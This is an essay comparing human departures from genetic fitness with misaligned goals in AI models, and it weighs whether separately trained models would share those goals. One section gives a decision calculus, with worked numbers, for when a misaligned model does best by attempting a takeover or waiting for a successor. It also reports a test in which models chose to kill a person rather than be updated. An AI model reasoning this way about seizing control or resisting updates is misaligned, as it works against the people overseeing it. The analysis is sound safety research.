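# Human departures from genetic fitness and whether AI models would share misaligned goals

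## The comparison between human evolution and AI training

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common in a population when they help their carriers leave more descendants. It shaped the human brain, yet people want many things that bring them no extra descendants. They like sweetness enough to manufacture sucralose, a sweetener with no energy or nutritional value. They have sex for pleasure and use contraception to prevent pregnancy. They compete for status even when winning brings them no additional children.

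Those motives are among the most common that humans have. Beyond them, people differ greatly in what they value. Some want six children, some want none, some enter a monastery, and some spend their thirties trying to make partner at a law firm.

Writers on AI risk have long used shared human motives that depart from genetic fitness as a warning. Developers train an AI model by selecting for some result, much as natural selection selected people for leaving descendants, and the finished model may have a goal other than that result. People also differ in how they depart from genetic fitness, which raises the question of whether separately trained models with misaligned goals would all have the same one.

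### Fitness, training and proxies

An organism's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to later generations, relative to others in its population. Because fitness is an expectation, a healthy young deer had high fitness even if lightning killed it before it could reproduce. Inclusive fitness also counts the organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, so helping a full sister raise a child counts half as much as raising one's own. Writers on AI often call this "inclusive genetic fitness". A departure from fitness is a motive or behaviour that predictably leaves fewer descendants than an available alternative, though how far people depart from fitness is disputed.

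An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how these weights are usually trained. They start out random, and the outputs are useless. After each attempt, an automated process adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely, and it repeats this billions of times. In reinforcement learning, a numerical reward for good results replaces the correct answer. A training run is the complete process, from starting weights to finished model. The random seed is a number that sets the random parts of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who changes only the seed gets a second model with the same design, data and rewards but a different starting point.

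A proxy is something an agent pursues that accompanied the selected or rewarded outcome in the past. Sweetness is a proxy for calories, and calories were a proxy for surviving to reproduce. Misgeneralization occurs when conditions change and the agent competently keeps pursuing the proxy, even though it no longer accompanies the outcome. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish an AI system that performs badly in a new setting from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. They cite a toy environment that rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept efficiently collecting keys it had no use for.

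### How the comparison developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the human half of the comparison in blog posts in 2007. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), takes its title phrase from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They proposed that an organism carries out the habits and drives that selection built into its ancestors, rather than working out what would maximize its fitness. Taste buds steered people toward sugar and fat when both were scarce. Taste buds have stayed the same but the food supply has changed, so ice cream now tastes better than anything in the ancestral environment.

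Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that selection did not build creatures that wanted fitness itself because early brains could not foresee how their actions would lead to reproduction. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which gets an animal through winter so that it can mate in spring, but no early brain could have followed that chain. Even humans had no explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Selection could build a brain that found apples pleasant and learned how to get more of them. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned for the drives they already had, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", because adding a planner to those drives was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around fitness.

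The comparison entered the technical literature with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines training that produces a model which itself searches for ways to reach some objective. The objective that the training process uses to select models may then differ from the one the finished model uses to select actions. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution and the human brain, giving the decision not to have children as a possible mismatch. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they leave their more careful arguments to the rest of the paper.

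Later writers relied more heavily on the comparison. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, made it the central analogy of *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), in which he predicted that at some point a powerful AI system's abilities would carry over to new domains but its good behaviour would not. In his analogy, apes ate because they were hungry, and when their descendants became clever enough to reason about fitness, they kept eating for enjoyment rather than for fitness, and they invented condoms. A few months later, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separated two claims that critics had conflated. The modest claim is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The ambitious claim is that if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He thought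 the modest claim should be uncontroversial and conceded that the ambitious one was more open to argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to general readers in chapter 4 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the chapter, developers cannot directly give a system the wish to help people. They can only train it on outward signs, such as expressions of approval, and a more powerful system might get those signs by drugging people into expressing happiness. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but a small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could make Oreos.

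### What the usual conclusion leaves open

Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, summarizes the argument before disputing its premises: evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, but humans did not end up explicitly pursuing it, so training an AI system for X need not produce a system whose goal is X.

Those steps don't compare one human with another, or one AI model with another. The conclusion could be true whether all misaligned models (those whose goals conflict with what people want from them) have the same alien objective or no two have the same one. A departure or a wrong goal is systematic here if most members of a species, or most trained models, share it in the same direction, and idiosyncratic if it differs from one individual or model to the next.

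A thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the difference between systematic and idiosyncratic wrong goals. An agent is trained to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might head for the door or for something red. If a hundred such agents were trained from different random seeds and ninety-five walked to the red objects, the wrong goal would be systematic. The wrong goals would be idiosyncratic if thirty went for red, twenty went for whatever stood at the end of a corridor, and the others scattered. Training would have failed in most of the runs either way, but the failures would look very different to anyone trying to predict or manage them.

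An outcome can be very hard to predict and still be the same in every case, as the human sweet tooth was. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the likely goals of AI systems to the peacock's tail, which nobody could have foreseen from the rules of natural selection, but all healthy peacocks grow one. The comparison therefore does not show that goals would vary from one AI system to the next. Soares's 2022 argument has the same gap. He describes the pressures toward competence as a well that capable systems slide into, with the system's objective as a free parameter. That means competence alone does not determine the goal, but the data and rewards might still determine it and produce the same goal each time.

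Other writers disagree, mostly in passing, about whether models would share misaligned goals. Ngo and colleagues propose that models are more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. For instance, if human raters regularly reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, a model may learn to be as convincing as possible instead of truthful. Two models whose raters make the same mistakes should then develop similar misaligned goals. The LessWrong forum question *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* takes the opposite view, that the values emerging from training should be "fairly chaotic" and should overlap little if developers make any effort to prevent the overlap.

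Yudkowsky and Soares report both unwanted behaviour shared by models from several developers and unwanted behaviour peculiar to one developer's model. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, they describe a contrived test by the AI company Anthropic in which nine of ten models, from several developers, chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update. They also list an incident involving only Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. Behaviour in a contrived test is weak evidence about goals, so neither incident settles much about whether models would share them.

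### Waiting for a successor or acting early

Whether AI models would share misaligned goals affects whether people would get a warning. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers would reject. It is capable enough to know this but too weak to have much chance of seizing control, and its developers will soon replace it. It can try to seize control now, or it can behave well and leave the attempt to a stronger successor.

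Let p be the probability that acting now succeeds and q the probability that a successor succeeds later. Score the model's own success as 1 and continued human control as 0. A successor with somewhat different goals would bring about a somewhat different world, which the present model values at a fraction s of its own success. Acting is then worth p, waiting is worth q × s, and waiting is better when

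q × s > p, or equivalently s > p/q.

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, waiting has a higher value than acting if s exceeds 0.1. If a model expects its successor to share nearly all of its goal, say s = 0.8, waiting has a value of 0.4, eight times the value of acting. At s = 0.02, its value is only 0.01, a fifth of the value of acting.

The bar of 0.1 is low. Suppose a successor's goal is either exactly the same as the present model's or worthless to it. Then s is just the probability of a match, and waiting breaks even at a one-in-ten chance. So we can hope for early warning only if the models' goals hardly overlap, which takes more than some variety among them, or if the successor is not much stronger. If q were only 0.08, the bar would rise to 0.625. The overlap also has to be in the outcomes the models want. Two models that each want high status for themselves have the same drive, but neither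 gains from the other's success.

The simple formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the successor no chance of success. If the successor would still have a 0.3 chance after a failure, then acting now is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 × s, and the value of s needed to justify waiting rises to about 0.23. A model therefore has less reason to wait if its successor could still succeed after it fails.

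The LessWrong question *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues for expecting early attempts. A model at roughly 70 to 120 percent of human ability may face deletion when testing ends, and it knows that more capable systems with other goals are coming, so even a poor chance of success may look worth taking. The failed attempt could be terrible (the post's example is a plan that kills 100,000 people), but it might frighten people into caution before a system arrives that can succeed. To encourage such early attempts, the post proposes changing the structure and random seed of each new model, so that successive models have little reason to cooperate.

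That proposal works only if differences in structure and seed make goals differ. If the data and rewards determine the goal, a new seed won't meaningfully change it, and s stays high. The decision also depends on what the model believes about s, so a model that wrongly expects its successors to agree with it would still wait. There would also be no warning if, as the post concedes, development jumps from a quarter of human ability to three times human ability.

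A model's successor could be the same model after further training, which may change its goals. This gives the model a reason to act quickly even if its developers never train a new one. People would hardly care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but the change would be a disaster for a model with the original goal. One could argue that a model that behaves well purely for strategic reasons already earns high reward, so training would not push its underlying goal to change. But training would not preserve the goal either, and might change it as a side effect of changing something else. A sufficiently capable model might learn to protect its goal from training, but it matters whether it learns this before or after it becomes able to attempt a takeover.

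If training changes a model's values gradually, the model has to choose when to act. Suppose each round of training keeps half of what the model values, while its chance of success rises from 0.05 now to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 over the next three rounds. Multiplying the chance of success by the share of its current values that remains gives 0.05 for acting now and 0.1, 0.125 or 0.075 for waiting one, two or three rounds, so the model does best by waiting two rounds. If each round kept only a fifth of its values, it would do best by acting immediately.

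Early systems may not reason like this. The calculation requires a model to have a stable goal, a view about how fast that goal will erode, and a way of comparing it with a similar goal, and current training does not obviously produce any of these. The weakest system able to attempt a takeover might be below human level at many tasks and have odd failings. Some such systems would probably make the attempt too early, and others would wait too long. A system with, say, a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would presumably have to be quite rational in general, but it could predict the world well and still reason poorly about its own future values, since training may never have exercised that skill.

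A misaligned model could also do something other than attempt a takeover or wait. People whose aims differ from their neighbours' rarely consider conquering the world, and a model with a poor chance of taking over might do better to admit that its goals differ and bargain. Its developers would then be warned of the misalignment without an attack.

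## What natural selection favours, and whether humans depart from it

### Why selection builds creatures that pursue proxies

Mutations produce new gene variants regardless of what an animal needs. Most have no effect or are harmful, but occasionally one helps its carriers reproduce, and selection may spread it until nearly every member of the species has it. Biologists call a feature that spread because of its useful effects an adaptation. The anthropologist Donald Symons stressed in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that calling something an adaptation is a claim about the past. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation because it helped people's ancestors reproduce, regardless of its effects today.

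Selection cannot prepare an animal for conditions its ancestors never met. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that an animal's genes are fixed at conception, before it encounters the world it will live in. Selection among people alive today may shape their descendants, but it had no part in shaping the people themselves. An adaptation keeps helping only as long as the present resembles the past in the ways the adaptation depends on.

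An adaptation also has to respond to something the animal can detect, which may be only a proxy for what affects fitness. Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as their main example. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant, so selection favoured avoiding such matings. People cannot see how closely related they are, but ancestral children could detect who had been around them constantly in their first years, and those companions were mostly siblings. A mechanism that dampened sexual interest in early companions therefore prevented most matings between siblings. In the twentieth century, Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy, and they grew up with little sexual interest in one another, even though they would have been suitable partners. The mechanism was still responding to shared childhood,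 which no longer indicated kinship.

Natural selection produced animals that want proxies for fitness rather than fitness itself. One reason, from Yudkowsky's essays, is that early brains could not follow the long chain from an act to its reproductive consequences. Symons argues that a general rule such as "maximize your offspring" would also be useless on its own, like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". It doesn't specify what to eat, whom to approach or when to run. An animal needs mechanisms for those particular problems, and once it has them, the general rule adds little.

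The rule would not even have a single meaning. Tooby and Cosmides note that sexual reproduction passes on different sets of genes by different routes, so no one course of action is best for all the genes in a body. For instance, a few human genes pass only from mothers to their children, so a son cannot pass them on.

Some researchers in the 1980s treated people as if they followed a general rule of this kind. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species might express one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied in different circumstances. Others compared the family sizes of people who married or fought in different ways, to see whether each practice led to more children. Symons, Tooby and Cosmides objected that this work confused the process of selection with its product. Selection resembles goal-seeking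 because it keeps whatever raises reproduction, but it does not follow that animals seek what selection favours, even though some of their mechanisms do seek goals, such as warmth or food. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits".

Symons takes an example from fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and wealthier Efe men were more likely to get wives. Someone who expects behaviour to maximize fitness would have to look for a hidden benefit of smoking. Symons saw no reason to expect one, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms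 that evolved without them.

Symons also questioned whether people can be said to have gone astray. A six-fingered hand departs from the normal human design, which has five fingers. But maximizing fitness is not part of the human design, so there is no "fitness-maximizing track" for people to leave. A "departure" from fitness therefore cannot mean a failure to do what human brains are built to do.

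### Whether numbers make humans a success

Soares argues that people do not want what selection favoured, largely by describing offers that a fitness maximizer would accept and most people would refuse. One offer is to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a module that works out more accurately than your feelings do where to settle and what to seek, and to make up for any loss in your attractiveness to mates. Another is to die now and have your atoms rearranged into something that would spread your genes as widely as possible, which most people find abhorrent. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who moved into silicon and no longer had genomes.

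These questions concern imaginary choices, and people's answers to such questions do not always predict their behaviour. Soares himself mentions a more specific worry, that no small change to human psychology would dramatically raise a person's fitness, because selection would already have produced it. That is a fair point about the environments in which humans evolved, but it is much weaker for a world with sperm banks, where a modestly stronger wish to donate could give a man dozens of extra children and selection has had only a few generations to act.

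The most direct challenge came from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) argued that evolution's objective, if it has anything like one, is the number of copies of an organism's genes, and that only this score matters. Humans have done extremely well by this measure, and he put their score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. On this view, contraception is a detail of a design that plainly works overall. Symons (1990) had reported a milder version of this argument from Tooby, who remarked that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, because there are so many more of them than before.

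Cannell added that if intelligence tended to break the link between brains and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that died out because their intelligence stopped them from reproducing. There are no such ruins, but only one species is known to have reached our level of technology, so their absence could equally mean that such species are rare.

In a comment on Cannell's post, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer TekhneMakre replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Selection within a species promotes genes that become more frequent relative to the alternatives, whatever happens to the total. In TekhneMakre's example, gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy in the population slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy slightly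 raises everyone's reproduction.

Some invented numbers make the result clear. Take a stable population in which each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and ignore sex for simplicity. Gene A gives its carriers 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, and it lowers everyone's output in proportion to how common it is, by 10 percent once all of them carry it. If p is the share of carriers, then

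non-carriers leave 1 − 0.1p offspring each, and carriers leave 1.05 × (1 − 0.1p).

The general harm appears in both expressions, so it cancels out. Carriers always leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, and gene A goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 190 generations. Once everyone has it, each individual leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 offspring. If nothing else changes, the population then halves about every twelve generations.

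Now suppose gene B lowers its carriers' output by 5 percent but would raise everyone's output by 10 percent if everyone carried it. A population in which everyone had gene B would grow by 4.5 percent a generation. The gene never spreads that far, because carriers always do worse than the non-carriers around them, and it disappears.

Something like gene A occurs in nature. Sotala, whose argument comes up below, cites an evolution textbook example in which some fruiting bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The shaded bushes die and the trees take over. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another, and each puts so much energy into its trunk that it produces less fruit than the bushes did.

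Other commenters found relative frequency an odd measure of success, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all ten survivors would count as perfectly successful. That is odd only if one assumes that evolution favours the survival of the species. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups. If such a gene spreads too far, its population suffers, which favours populations with defences against genes of this kind, and organisms do have many defences against genetic parasites. TekhneMakre accepted that groups and species compete, but held that competition between gene variants inside the human lineage accounted for the vast majority of human design. He also allowed that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to expand, until it fills its niche.

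I think TekhneMakre has the stronger argument in this exchange. Population size is a poor guide to what an animal is built to pursue. As another commenter under the post noted, cattle are more successful than humans by total body mass, because people breed them for food. That doesn't mean cattle have goals well suited to spreading their genes.

### Where the two writers ended up

TekhneMakre and Cannell continued their exchange in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell stated his case with two functions. E(W) is how good a state of the world W is for human fitness, and B(W) is how good it is as judged by human brains. He argued that people have reshaped the world to increase B for some ten thousand years, and that E has risen enormously in that time. He concluded that any difference between B and E has had only a small net effect.

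This is a reasonable limit on the harm done so far. It shows much less about whether the two functions are alike, because people with very different aims would all have had a use for more food and less disease. TekhneMakre made a similar point in the dialogue, saying that technology gives people power and that extra copies of their DNA have been a temporary result. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do with power when they are free to choose. Cannell objected that the word "temporary" assumed a future decline that nobody had observed. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated and felt intentions are evidence we already have.

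They also disagreed about what an individual's failure to reproduce shows. Cannell thought it showed nothing, since in many species most individuals never reproduce and selection depends on some doing worse than others. It made no difference to his argument whether an animal died young or "chose" not to breed. TekhneMakre replied by asking whether the individual would obviously have reproduced more if it had simply been trying to. He thought the answer was yes for many humans. His examples were that few men are keen to donate sperm, and that many people who could raise a child have sex while making sure they don't conceive one.

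Cannell pointed to people who do seem to pursue fitness, including men who have broken the law to father children through sperm donation. He also argued that a brain running on 20 watts could not calculate fitness directly, so a collection of proxies was the best available design. TekhneMakre granted that a few people do pursue fitness, perhaps including women who freely choose to have a dozen children. He did not include Elon Musk, who has many children but could have far more if he donated sperm. Cannell's point about 20 watts explains why people have proxies, but it doesn't show that the proxies still work. People need little calculation to see that donating sperm would produce more children than not donating it.

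By the end, TekhneMakre had given up part of his original position. He had been willing to say that humans were misaligned with evolution's utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to bring about. He now thought that evolution had no utility function, since it does not plan ahead or prefer one distant future to another. Similarly, a program that searches for fast chip layouts finds very unusual ones without having any preference about the rest of the world.

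TekhneMakre introduced two terms to replace the old description. Humans are "selection-misaligned", because a process that selected hard for one thing produced planners that pursue another. A "values-misaligned" agent overrides the goals of the agent that made it. Evolution has no goals to override, but AI developers do. He held that the original warning still holds for selection-misalignment, because an AI system need not end up pursuing the criterion used to select it.

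Cannell did not accept the change. In his view, any process that keeps pushing the world in one direction has a utility function, and evolution pushes toward fitness. Much of this disagreement is over words, because a direction of change is different from a preference about the future, and each writer was right about one of them. They never settled whether an individual's intentions matter to the comparison.

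### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and the traits it favours keep changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot darkened the cities. Birds could then spot pale moths more easily, and dark moths became the majority. Pale moths returned when the air became cleaner. At each stage selection favoured a particular wing colour, and fitness was never a separate trait it could favour.

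Sotala makes the point with a breeding exercise. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and a single gene with a pale variant and a dark variant sets their colour. Of these moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed, along with 36 of the second and 8 of the third. Each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs to the next generation.

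| | Copies before | Copies after | Copies after per copy before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale variant | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark variant | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The pale variant rises from 60 percent of all copies to 67.5 percent. Its fitness is 45, against 32.5 for the dark variant, and those figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. The breeder was selecting for paleness, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala argues that we should describe natural selection in the same way, because the arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting.

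Sotala also argues that people still have the goals selection gave them. These include having sex, having children and looking after them, along with many goals unrelated to children, and people have always weighed them against one another. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Sotala cites anthropological reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have large ones. On this view, a modern couple with one child weighs its desires in the same evolved way, but in different circumstances. A developer who consistently trained an AI system for one thing might then expect the system to keep to it at least as well as humans have kept to their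 mix of goals.

The first reply posted under the essay accepts most of these facts but denies that they undermine the comparison. It argues that nature does not select traits at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived better there, and pale moths spread elsewhere for the same reason, so survival and reproduction are better candidates for what selection favours than any particular colour. The breeder, by contrast, picks a colour first, and fitness follows from that choice. The reply compares natural selection to the training of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which rewards winning throughout, even though a tactic that earns reward against weak opponents may stop earning it when the opponents improve.

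The reply also points out that the warning doesn't depend on people having acquired new goals. They could keep every drive their ancestors had and still leave fewer descendants, because the same drives now have different consequences. An AI system could likewise behave well in training because of a drive that leads to something terrible in other conditions.

Sotala responded by separating two claims. Sotala agrees with the weaker one, that a goal, once created, keeps operating when circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect that explains why it exists. Sotala rejects the stronger one, that human behaviour has diverged completely from what selection favoured, so we should expect an AI system's behaviour to become unrecognizable too. The replier thought the argument needed only the weaker claim. The two therefore agree that proxies can persist after they stop being useful, but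 differ somewhat on how worried to be.

### What counts as a departure

Defining a departure as a shortfall against an available alternative holds up fairly well against these arguments. The definition does not require evolution to have wishes, so it is compatible with TekhneMakre's concession. Symons objected that talk of going off track requires people to have a fitness-maximizing design, but this definition does not. It also applies whether we call fitness the target of selection or a measure of its strength, since either way we can compare what a person does with what else that person could have done.

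The comparison has to hold the person's abilities and circumstances fixed and change only what they are trying to do. A man who tries for a child for twenty years but is infertile has not departed from fitness, but a man who could easily have had children and preferred his career has departed from it, unless he used the career to help his siblings have two extra children for each child he gave up.

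Infanticide among foragers is not necessarily a departure from what natural selection favours either. A mother who must carry her children from camp to camp might end up with more surviving children by raising fewer. This explanation seems less plausible for many people in rich countries, though birth records are needed to show how family size affects later generations. Symons observed that most people in industrial societies know they could have many more children, because they know of couples with ordinary means who do.

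Cannell's measure does not show whether departures are systematic, because it gives a species only one score. The same score could come from a population in which everyone wants two children or from one in which half want four and half want none. On his view, humans have not departed from fitness as a species, and individual failures are variation that averages out across a large population.

Nearly all people leave fewer descendants than they could have. That they all miss in the same direction is partly an effect of the measure, since nobody can leave more descendants than the best available alternative would produce. A monk and a lawyer who puts off having children until it is too late both fall short, but they want quite different things. To call a departure systematic, we need to find a motive that most people share, such as a liking for sweetness that persists even when the food has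 no calories.

Sotala's account can help explain human departures from genetic fitness even if one rejects its conclusion about AI. If nearly everyone has the same basic desires but weighs them differently, these departures could come from shared drives and still lead to lives that vary from person to person.

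## Why a species shares some departures while its members differ

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that sexual reproduction keeps complicated mental mechanisms nearly the same in everyone while allowing many smaller differences. This would explain how people could share basic drives but weigh them differently, even though genes help build the brain and everyone except an identical twin has a unique set of genes.

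### Why sex keeps complex mechanisms alike

A complex organ or mental mechanism takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so a combination that worked well in one person usually breaks up in that person's children. Tooby and Cosmides use the reproductive organs as an example. If only women carried the genes for the female organs and only men carried those for the male ones, their children would inherit a random mixture and would be unlikely to have either set in working order. In fact, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both sets, and a single gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them.

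Some simple arithmetic shows how strict the requirement is. Take a mechanism that needs ten particular gene variants, and assume that having one of them makes a person no more likely to have the others. If half the population carries each variant, the share of people with all ten is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 1 person in 1,000.

If a mechanism depends on ten genetic variants and 99 percent of people carry each one, about 90 percent of people (0.99¹⁰) have the whole mechanism. If it depends on a hundred variants, only 37 percent do, and 99.9 percent of people would have to carry each variant to bring the share back to about 90 percent.

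Someone who happens to have one copy of each of ten rare variants, and whose partner has none of them, would pass the full set to only about one child in a thousand.

Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2008 in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, with more attention to the order in which the parts evolve. If gene B does nothing without gene A, selection favours B only weakly until A is common. If six interdependent genes were each present in 10 percent of people, only one person in a million would have all six, so the combination would do little to spread any of them. Complex mechanisms therefore evolve one gene at a time, each building on genes that nearly everyone already has. Yudkowsky concluded that there can be no X-Men, the comic-book mutants born with elaborate powers that other people lack.

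One commenter under the post objected that B can spread even if A is far from universal. If 20 percent of the population has A, then B works in one carrier out of five, and an advantage of 5 percent shrinks to an average of 1 percent. That is still enough for B to spread, provided it does no harm in people without A. The objection is correct, but it mostly affects how A and B become universal. As B spreads, A becomes more useful too, and both tend to end up in everyone. The average advantage also shrinks quickly as a gene needs more partners. If it needs nine and each is at 50 percent, the same 5 percent advantage falls to about 0.01 percent, which chance could easily outweigh.

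Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences, so a trait that everyone inherits in the same form has a heritability of zero. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of having two legs. Genes specify the number of legs, but almost nobody is born with a different number, so there are almost no differences for genes to explain. High heritability is therefore no evidence that selection designed a trait, and may be evidence against it, since selection tends to use up the genetic variation it acts on.

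### Objections to the argument

In *Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller gives several reasons to doubt that the argument establishes a universal human nature. Some come from the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who pointed to a small marine crustacean with males of three sizes. Large males guard groups of females inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium males get in by imitating females. Genetic differences determine which kind a male becomes, and all three have equal reproductive success.

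Tooby and Cosmides had allowed that one gene can select between whole designs, as happens with the sexes, as long as everybody carries the other genes for each design. They expected such switches to be rare in human personality, because a switch fixed at conception can't adjust to the conditions a person grows up in. Their argument doesn't rule switches out, though, and Buller is right that people could have several.

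The ruff, a wading bird, is a harder case. Its males also come in three kinds. Independents hold small territories and fight, paler Satellites court alongside them, and Faeders look like females. The difference depends on a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. McGrath (2023), in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*, explains that such a flip largely stops the two versions from exchanging genes, so a block of variants passes to the offspring together. The block in the ruff holds up to 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*. The arithmetic above assumed that variants are inherited independently, which is not true here. Tooby and Cosmides had written that nobody had observed a block of a hundred cooperating genes in humans or should expect to. The ruff shows that a species can have one, though it seems to have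 drawbacks. Birds with two flipped copies die, and *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* reports that captive Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs than females without the flip.

Buller also doubts Tooby and Cosmides's comparison with anatomy, which leads them to expect that everyone has the same mental organs, just as everyone has a stomach and two lungs. Uniformity in large structures does not guarantee uniformity in small ones, and the proposed mental mechanisms are much finer than a lung. Human evolution has not stopped, either. Guppies that researchers moved to streams with fewer predators evolved later maturity and larger offspring within 18 generations, and humans have had about 400 generations since farming began. In that time some populations have evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood, although Tooby and Cosmides can accept this example because a single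 gene is enough to produce the ability.

Buller's most far-reaching objection is that genes may not specify finished mental mechanisms. In his account, genes direct an early overgrowth of brain connections, and experience then prunes them. For example, young infants look longer at three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, but they don't prefer real faces to such blobs. Skilled face recognition develops later, in children who see faces every day. If Buller is right, adults have similar mechanisms partly because they grew up in similar surroundings.

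Which account is right matters only a little for shared departures from fitness. A mechanism that nearly everyone has will misfire in nearly everyone when conditions change, whether genes or a shared upbringing made it common. But if experience builds the mechanism, children who grow up after the change might develop it differently. The genetic argument alone also can't show that a particular motive is species-typical, meaning present in nearly all normally developing people. It makes this likely for motives that depend on many genes, but researchers still have to check.

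### Why people still differ

People differ partly because copying errors keep adding mutations to the gene pool. Each person has about 70 new mutations, according to *The evolution of personality disorders* (Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro, 2023), a review of why evolution has left so much variety in personality. Thousands of genes affect the brain, so many mutations disturb it slightly, and selection cannot remove the mildly harmful ones as fast as they arise.

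*Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) reports genetic evidence for this balance. The study compared 54 traits that depend mainly on the brain, including schizophrenia and neuroticism scores, with 110 other traits. Mutations in an unusually large part of the genome could affect the brain-related traits, and selection acted more strongly on the variants involved. The result does not show that selection acted on neuroticism itself, because the fitted model assumes that each variant affects many traits. A variant that makes someone more anxious may be disappearing because of its effects elsewhere in the body.

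The balance between mutation and selection seems to explain serious mental illness better than ordinary personality. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro note that older fathers pass on more mutations and that their children have a higher risk of schizophrenia, but not of personality disorders. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, tested the idea in about 7,800 people from Wisconsin. They measured how much of each person's genome consisted of matching stretches from both parents, which expose harmful variants that a different second copy would mask. People with more of these stretches scored lower on openness, but the effect was tiny, at about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in matching stretches.

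Tooby and Cosmides proposed disease as another source of variety. Parasites breed so fast that they can adapt to one host's proteins within that host's lifetime, which prepares them to infect anyone with the same proteins. Selection therefore favours people with unusual proteins. Tooby and Cosmides compare the result to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The occupants find them identical, but termites from the first cannot eat the other two. As a side effect, differences in proteins cause small differences in how quickly people get angry or how sharply they taste something.

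Selection can also favour different temperaments at different times or in different places, and if conditions keep changing, no one temperament replaces the others. Among female great tits, a common European songbird, bold birds survive better in harsh years, when they have to explore for food, and shy birds survive better in years of plenty, when bold ones get into more fights. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro report that among Tsimane women in Bolivia, extraverted or industrious women tended to have more children than others near towns, but fewer in the forest.

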